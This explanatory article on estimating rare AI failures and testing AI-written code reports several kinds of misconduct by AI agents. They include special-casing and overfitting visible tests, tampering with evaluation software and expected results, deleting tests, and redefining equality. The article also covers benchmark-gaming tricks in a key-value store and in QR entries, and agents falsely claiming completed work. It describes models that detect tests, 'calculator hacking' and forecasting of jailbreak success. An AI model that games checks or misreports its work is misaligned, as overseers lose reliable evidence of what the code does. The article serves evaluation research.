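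The forecast relies on how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants c and k. The researchers estimated the two constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose Q is one in a million for 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. At that pace it falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should succeed about once in 60 attempts.

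Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was larger, at 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

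Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. The queries in the test and the forecast also came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to what works. The method also needs risk to vary gradually across queries, with the dangerous ones at the high end. It could not have forecast the fault in the original medicine-order check, where q(x) is 1 for a violating order and 0 for every other, because a sample without a violation provides no evidence that one exists.

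Estimating q(x) for each query can take thousands of runs. Angell and colleagues reduced this number by changing the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighting each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model gives a certain answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They then used the estimates to forecast the worst results on unseen queries, with good accuracy. But they had split rewordings of the same requests at random between the tested and unseen queries, so the two sets were very similar. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

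*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids that requirement. The tool keeps the inputs with the most severe results, generates similar ones and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds and 30% of the last group cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The tool needs a graded measure of severity, such as answer length, so a bare "approve" is not enough. Its inputs are strings of words derived from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in actual use.

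OpenAI instead builds tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among kinds whose frequency later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 84% of the time.

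Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the test system and the real one. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, though they were better than that assumption for the rates that changed.

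Realistic conversations are also harder for a language model to recognise as tests. This matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that ordinary unit tests don't have. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations and tasks as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the material from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

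Even this approach can't reliably find the rarest failures by sampling alone. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

### A trial with 106,000 women

A hospital can also measure harm directly, by comparing patients whose care involved the software with patients whose care did not. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) did this for breast cancer screening in Sweden. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening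 or within two years of the last one.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, which lets readers estimate the number of cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, approximately | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

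The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was only 11 women (82 with AI and 93 without). Counts like these vary by chance by about their square root, so the difference between them varies by about √(82 + 93), or 13. The trial's 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This met the trial's formal goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as this trial had.

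Suppose the software caused one additional missed cancer per 10,000 women. That would add about five cases to the 82, too few to distinguish from chance. Five cases would stand out if the harm never occurred otherwise, but cancers are missed with or without AI. The hospital's medicine check has the same problem, because patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed even when every order was right. A trial can therefore show that software works well on average without ruling out a rare failure. It is more likely to reveal one if somebody also examines the individual cases.

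### A proved rule that checks every output

Engineers can put a small, conventional program after a learned model to block forbidden outputs. Suppose a language model decides on orders by itself, and a final rule changes "approve" to "stop" whenever the hospital's database lists both a blood thinner and weak kidneys for the patient. A solver can prove that the system never approves such an order, whatever the model outputs. Because the proof doesn't depend on the model, it still holds after retraining.

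The guarantee covers only the data the rule receives. If the blood thinner appears only in the doctor's note and a language model has to extract it, the proof remains valid, but it shows only that the software never approves an order after the model has reported both risks. Suppose 1 in 400 orders is for a patient with both risks, which is the rate if each occurs independently in 5% of orders, and the model misses one of them in 1% of those orders. The software then approves 1 dangerous order in 40,000. With 10 million orders a year, that makes 250 dangerous approvals, four times as many as the original fault caused under the same assumptions.

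A program can check that a dose is below a limit or that a drug is on an approved list, but some properties, such as whether advice to a patient is misleading, can't be written as rules. A second learned model could judge the advice, but its judgment wouldn't be a proof. The two models may also fail on the same inputs, as separately written programs can, and then the second adds little. Adding more rules can create conflicts with the existing ones.

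### Human review of rare errors

The hospital could ask a pharmacist to check every approval. If 1 approval in 40,000 is dangerous and each check takes ten seconds, the pharmacist would see a dangerous one on average once in about 111 hours of checking. Someone who sees errors that rarely may stop expecting them and come to trust the software. The usual accuracy figures wouldn't reveal this, because a pharmacist who approved everything unread would still be right 39,999 times in 40,000.

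Breast screening is a similar task. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. In the Swedish trial's group without AI, screening found 73.8% of cancers, so about a quarter went undetected even with two trained readers. Some of those tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time of the screening, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of rarity from the difficulty of the images.

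The trial gives some reassurance about over-reliance on AI. Radiologists with AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms, so any harm from trusting the software too much did not outweigh its benefits overall. The improvement did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The overall figures also don't show how often radiologists dismissed a visible cancer because the software had rated the image low-risk. That error matters when a hospital relies on human review to catch the software's mistakes.

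A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch dangerous orders by planting fake ones in their work and removing them before anyone dispenses the medicine. A pharmacist who checks 2,000 orders a day, with one planted error in every 200, would see ten a day, enough to estimate within weeks what share the pharmacist catches. Planting errors also makes dangerous orders less rare in the pharmacist's work. However, the planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, and the hospital can plant only the kinds it already knows about.

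## Programs and tests written by AI

Suppose the hospital asks a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run programs, to write the medicine-order check, and gives it the developer's five tests. The agent writes a draft, runs the tests, fixes whatever made one fail, and stops when all five pass. This process removes only the faults that the tests detect. The agent would fix a draft that approves the "Both risks" order, because a test fails, but it would not fix one that approves every urgent specialist order, because all five tests still pass.

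The final pass is also weaker evidence than usual because, as Littlewood and Wright explained, a system that is retested after every failure will eventually pass by luck. Suppose each draft breaks the safety property on its own random tenth of all inputs. Only one draft in 194 would pass 50 random tests. The passing draft that the agent eventually reaches still fails on 10% of inputs, although the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on its failure rate.

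Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, gives a bound that allows for this. If the program is final before anyone draws the N random tests, and it passes them all, the rule of three holds. If the agent could see the tests while choosing among programs of at most ℓ bits, the bound at 95% confidence becomes

$$p\le\frac{(\ell+1)\ln 2+3}{N}$$

The extra term accounts for the number of possible programs. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of that length, and each bad one has a small chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes can be up to 2^(ℓ+1) times the chance for a single program. For a program of 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, the bound is uninformative until N exceeds about 6,900. This is a worst case because it allows for every program of that length, including those no agent would write.

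### Overfitting and special-casing

A program overfits its tests when it does better on them than on other inputs of the same kind. An agent can cause this just by keeping every change that raises the score. Special-casing goes further, because the program recognises a test and treats it differently:

```
if order == make_order(blood_thinner=True, weak_kidneys=True):
    return "stop"
return "approve"
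```

This program passes all five of the developer's tests. It stops the one order in the "Both risks" test and approves the other 262,143 possible orders for patients with both risks. Adding more visible tests makes overfitting harder, but an agent that special-cases tests can add a line for each new one.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) draws a similar distinction between programs that pass because the tests are incomplete and those that pass because the agent took a shortcut, such as looking up the published solution. An automated review of one model's training runs found that the model had overfitted its code to visible tests in 30% of them, tampered with the evaluation software in 8%, and tampered with the tests' expected results in 4%. The runs with overfitting passed less often than average (52% compared with 60%), perhaps because the model overfitted mostly on tasks it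 could not solve properly.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted tests, and others redefined comparison operators, changing what counts as "equal".

### The key-value store

A key-value store saves data (values) under names (keys) and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) presents Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write a complete store for a particular workload and revise it to make it faster. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster and still passed every correctness test.

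A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, found a random-number generator in the code for reading values. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed, so the agent's program kept only the 16-byte seed and recalculated the value at every read. In one of the paper's example workloads, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB, well over the memory limit of 8 GB, but the seeds would need only 4 GB. A real user's data does not follow a formula, so the program would have lost it.

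The correctness test checked the property that each read returns the last value written, rather than a list of examples. The program satisfied this property on every input the benchmark could produce, so more inputs from the same benchmark would not have helped.

Another store was fast because it used each key directly as a position in a table, which worked because the keys in its test data were whole numbers with few gaps. With other kinds of keys, two could be assigned the same position, and the store would return the wrong data without warning.

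Liu and colleagues recommend using values that contain random data hidden from the program and changed on every run, randomly reshuffling the keys, and restarting the store to check whether the data survives. Jitskit also has an auditing agent that regularly reads the code for such tricks and adds tests against them. With these safeguards, its stores still beat the best existing system on all 18 workloads, by a factor of up to 4.6. The agents therefore found real improvements as well as false ones, and speed measurements alone could not distinguish between them.

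### Five entries for a numerical routine

In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write code for graphics processors, held a competition to write the fastest code for QR factorization. This is a standard calculation that rewrites a matrix (a grid of numbers) as the product of two simpler matrices. The winning entry was 107 times faster than the baseline, which used a routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

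Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, audited the five highest-ranked entries. They used the competition's input generator, accuracy checker and type of processor, and changed only the inputs. The last column below gives the chance that a program with the failure rate found in the audit would pass 12 randomly chosen cases.

| Entry | Failures in the 12 scored cases | Failures in 1,050 new cases | Chance of passing 12 by luck |
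|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 155 | 15% |
| 2nd | 0 | 46 | 58% |
| 3rd | 0 | 327 | 1% |
| 4th | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| 5th | 0 | 357 | 0.7% |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | – |

The comparison is rough because the scored cases were not randomly selected from the audit's mix. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for the third and fifth entries. Four of the five contained code that detected certain matrices from the way the generator builds them and handled those separately. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a particular pattern, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

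The fourth entry used its own fast methods on some inputs and a standard routine on the rest. All three of its failures came from the fast methods.

The organisers allowed coding agents but did not require them, so the audit does not measure AI-written code alone. The maker of the fifth-ranked entry, who was new to QR, reported running nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days. That many attempts against a known set of cases give ample opportunity to fit an entry to those cases, with or without AI.

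### Visible and hidden cases in AgentSWE

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between performance on visible and hidden cases. They asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. Each coding agent could test its work on a few visible cases. The researchers then froze the resulting agent and ran it on hidden cases.

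Eleven of the runs that built an agent from scratch had a final score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, and one of them had hard-coded its two visible cases. These figures exaggerate overfitting, both because the hidden cases were designed to cover written requirements that the visible ones left out and because selecting the runs with the highest visible scores also selects for luck.

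The comparison is fairer for the tasks that involved improving an existing agent, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of these 25 runs. In one run, the coding agent wrote separate instructions for each visible category of task and chose among them by keyword. The score rose 59.4 points on visible cases and fell 15.1 on hidden ones.

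Visible cases still help an agent write a better program. The average hidden score on the translation task rose from 0 without any visible cases to 34.3 with two, but did not improve further with four. On a task that involved making presentations, the average fell from 33.5 with two cases to 15.2 with four. Each average comes from only three runs.

### SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject correct programs, which makes it hard to judge an AI programmer by its score. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects and uses tests to decide whether an AI model has solved each one. It was a standard measure of AI coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI recommended replacing it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

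OpenAI examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, because the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Of the 138 tasks audited, 35.5% had tests that required particular function names missing from the task description, and 18.8% had tests that checked unrelated features, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026).

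OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a flawed test that rejects good code for using a different function name, so a higher score might reflect better memory rather than skill.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified were also too lenient. Krentsel and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 7.8% of the solutions the benchmark accepted failed the original developers' tests. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

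### A missing rule in a board game

Aguilar Martín studied what happens when random tests almost never reach a rule that matters in use. A language model wrote the rules of a game as a program, and another program used those rules to plan its moves in the game. An automatic check accepted the written rules only if they agreed with the real ones on every move of about 40 games of random moves.

The game resembles chess on a five-by-five board, and a player wins by capturing the opposing general. Aguilar Martín added one rule: if both generals survive 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. According to the paper, it decided about half of the games between competent players (copies of the player program). That looks too high, because only 28% to 43% of competent games lasted 100 moves in the paper's other measurements. Still, all of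 these figures are far above the 2.5% for random games.

When the instructions left this rule out, 9 of the 20 versions the model wrote passed the check. In all nine cases, the rule had not decided any game in the sample. With these nine versions, the player program scored 34.5% against an opponent that used the real rules, counting a draw as half a win. Two players with the real rules each scored about 50%.

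The nine versions might have had other faults, so Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written version that lacked only this rule. Over 4,800 games, it scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a player with the full rules. Yet it described at least 98% of the positions correctly, so an average over all positions can hide an error in the few that decide the game.

The expected harm from such an omission is

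$$\text{harm}=\text{cost}\times(1-r)^N$$

Here r is the share of random games that the rule decides and N is the number of random games in the check, so (1 − r)ᴺ is the chance that the check misses the rule. The cost is how much worse the player does if the rule is missing. Crucially, r depends on how the tests choose moves, while the cost depends on how the program is used. Aguilar Martín varied r by changing the move limit and calculated the harm for a cost of 12 percentage points, a rounded figure from several measurements:

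| Share of random games the rule decides | Chance that 40 random games miss it | Expected harm (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 5.6% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 2.5% | 36% | 4.3 |
| 0.7% | 77% | 9.2 |

The table assumes that the effort required stays the same as the rule becomes rarer under random play. Measurements roughly support this. When the limit rose from 30 moves to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competently played games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%.

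Many games don't have this problem. In Connect Four, the rules that mattered most to a competent player also decided 12% to 38% of random games, so 40 random games would almost certainly reveal them. Aguilar Martín had to search for a game in which skilled and random players end up in such different positions.

Giving the models more example games did not help. In 120 further runs with two models and between 40 and 200 initial games, none of the programs included the missing rule. With 200 games, the check rejected all 20 programs by the larger model, so the examples were enough to reveal the fault but did not lead to a fix. When the written instructions included the rule, all 20 versions passed and played almost as well as the real rules. The experiments used only models of the GPT-5 family, so other models might infer more from examples.

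### One competent game among 2,000

Aguilar Martín designed another game, Beacon, to maximize the difference between random and competent play. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On each turn, one of two moves is safe, depending on the player's type, and the other loses immediately. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, which the earlier moves have revealed.

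A competent player always survives, but two random players both survive with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. So there is a 97% chance that none of 2,000 random games reaches the final round.

Aguilar Martín then wrote by hand a faulty program that works out the opponent's type correctly until the final round, when it gives the opposite answer. It passed all 8,156 comparisons from 2,000 random games. It lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with a correct program, whereas two correct programs always draw.

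Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players exposed the fault. That game reached the final round, where four comparisons failed, so the check rejected the program. The competent players used the correct rules because relying on the program under test might have led them away from its fault.

A team without a correct version can't generate such games this way, but people who know the subject can choose test cases instead. For example, a pharmacist who adds a few of the most dangerous orders to a large random sample may find a fault that the sample misses.

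### When AI writes the tests

An agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If it reads "urgent specialist orders go through" as having no exceptions, it will write rule 1 and a test that expects "approve" for the dangerous order. The studies described earlier found that language models also copy mistakes from faulty code into tests.

Sion and April point out that even when the agent understands the task and writes a correct program, its tests cover only the behaviour it thought of. A later change can therefore break other behaviour without making any test fail.

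Researchers compared tests written by the AI agent that built a program with tests written by a verifier, an AI model that started fresh without the builder's conversation or tests. They used three small services that keep data between requests, two of them written by other developers' models. The programs were correct, so the researchers planted 46 faults in them. The verifier's tests detected significantly more of the faults (p = 0.006) because the builders' tests missed subtle interactions. The verifier also found ambiguities in the specification, but it occasionally wrote a test with a wrong expected result.

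Using a verifier from a different AI company did not improve detection further. If this holds more widely, a team can get most of the benefit by starting a new session with the same model. But three small services with planted faults are limited evidence.

Sion and April recommend that the verifier write its first tests from the specification alone, before it sees the code, and that nobody change those tests afterwards. The verifier can then read the code and add tests with methods such as mutation testing and fuzzing. This order keeps the code from influencing the expected results, but a misleading specification can still mislead both the builder and the verifier. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about adding AI reviewers, who may all overlook the same omission if they work from the same documents.

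Generated tests also have to run. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for 1,860 test plans for computer chips. The AI service accepted 1,857 responses as correctly formatted, but only nine met the rules for execution. The study's instructions had left out a rule about resetting the chip, so the result doesn't show that AI models write bad tests. The team has to count the tests that ran, as with the release gate that passed although some checks had not run.

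### Checks that an agent cannot prepare for

Testing with fresh hidden inputs has the strongest evidence, since it exposed failures in all five competition entries. It also takes little effort. For the medicine-order check, 47 random orders drawn after the program is final have a 95% chance of including one that rule 1 wrongly approves.

Hidden inputs become less useful as the agent learns about them. Sion and April suggest telling the builder only which input failed, what the program did and which requirement it broke, without showing the test itself. Each such report still reveals something about the hidden inputs, so Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping some inputs out of development and using them only for a final evaluation. Hidden inputs also have to differ from the visible ones in a way that exposes the problem. New matrices were enough to expose the QR entries, but new values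 from the benchmark's formula would not have exposed the key-value store.

Testers can judge the results on new inputs by checking whether they satisfy a property, as in property-based testing. When an AI has rewritten an existing program, testers can also compare the new version with the old one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIChilles* with 30 programs that AI agents had repeatedly revised to raise a score. Their tool searched for permitted inputs on which the new version did worse than the human-written original.

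The tool found 49 weaknesses. In 25 cases the new program was much slower on some inputs, in 11 it used much more memory, in six it gave worse solutions, and in seven it crashed or returned an invalid result. For one task, assigning AI models to processors, an agent had replaced 45 lines of code with 456 lines that scored better on the benchmark but did worse on other workloads.

Penalising such weaknesses during development prevented them, whereas warning the agents about them in their instructions did not. However, the improvements shrank, and some programs ended up close to the human-written original, so part of the earlier gain had depended on ignoring inputs outside the benchmark. Once the search for weaknesses is part of development, the agent can fit its program to that search too, so the final evaluation needs a different check.

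A team can also monitor how an agent reaches its result. In *The Verification Horizon*, combining this monitoring with the removal of badly matched tasks and tests reduced the share of tasks solved through shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved properly rose from 40% to 61%. The true share solved through shortcuts may be higher, because monitoring counts only the shortcuts it detects.

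Sion and April propose replacing the single "all tests passed" result with a report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. In their example, a payment system must never charge twice when a customer retries. The report includes a sequence of requests that breaks this rule, and lists simultaneous retries on several servers as untested. A person then decides whether to release the software. The study did not produce such reports, so it offers no evidence that they lead to better decisions.

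The builder should not write this report from memory. In nine of the 61 final reports that Wang and colleagues checked, coding agents claimed to have completed something, but their own records contradicted the claim. Software can list some of the omissions directly from the tests. The developer's five tests for the medicine-order check use five of the 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, so software could list the other eleven, including 1111.
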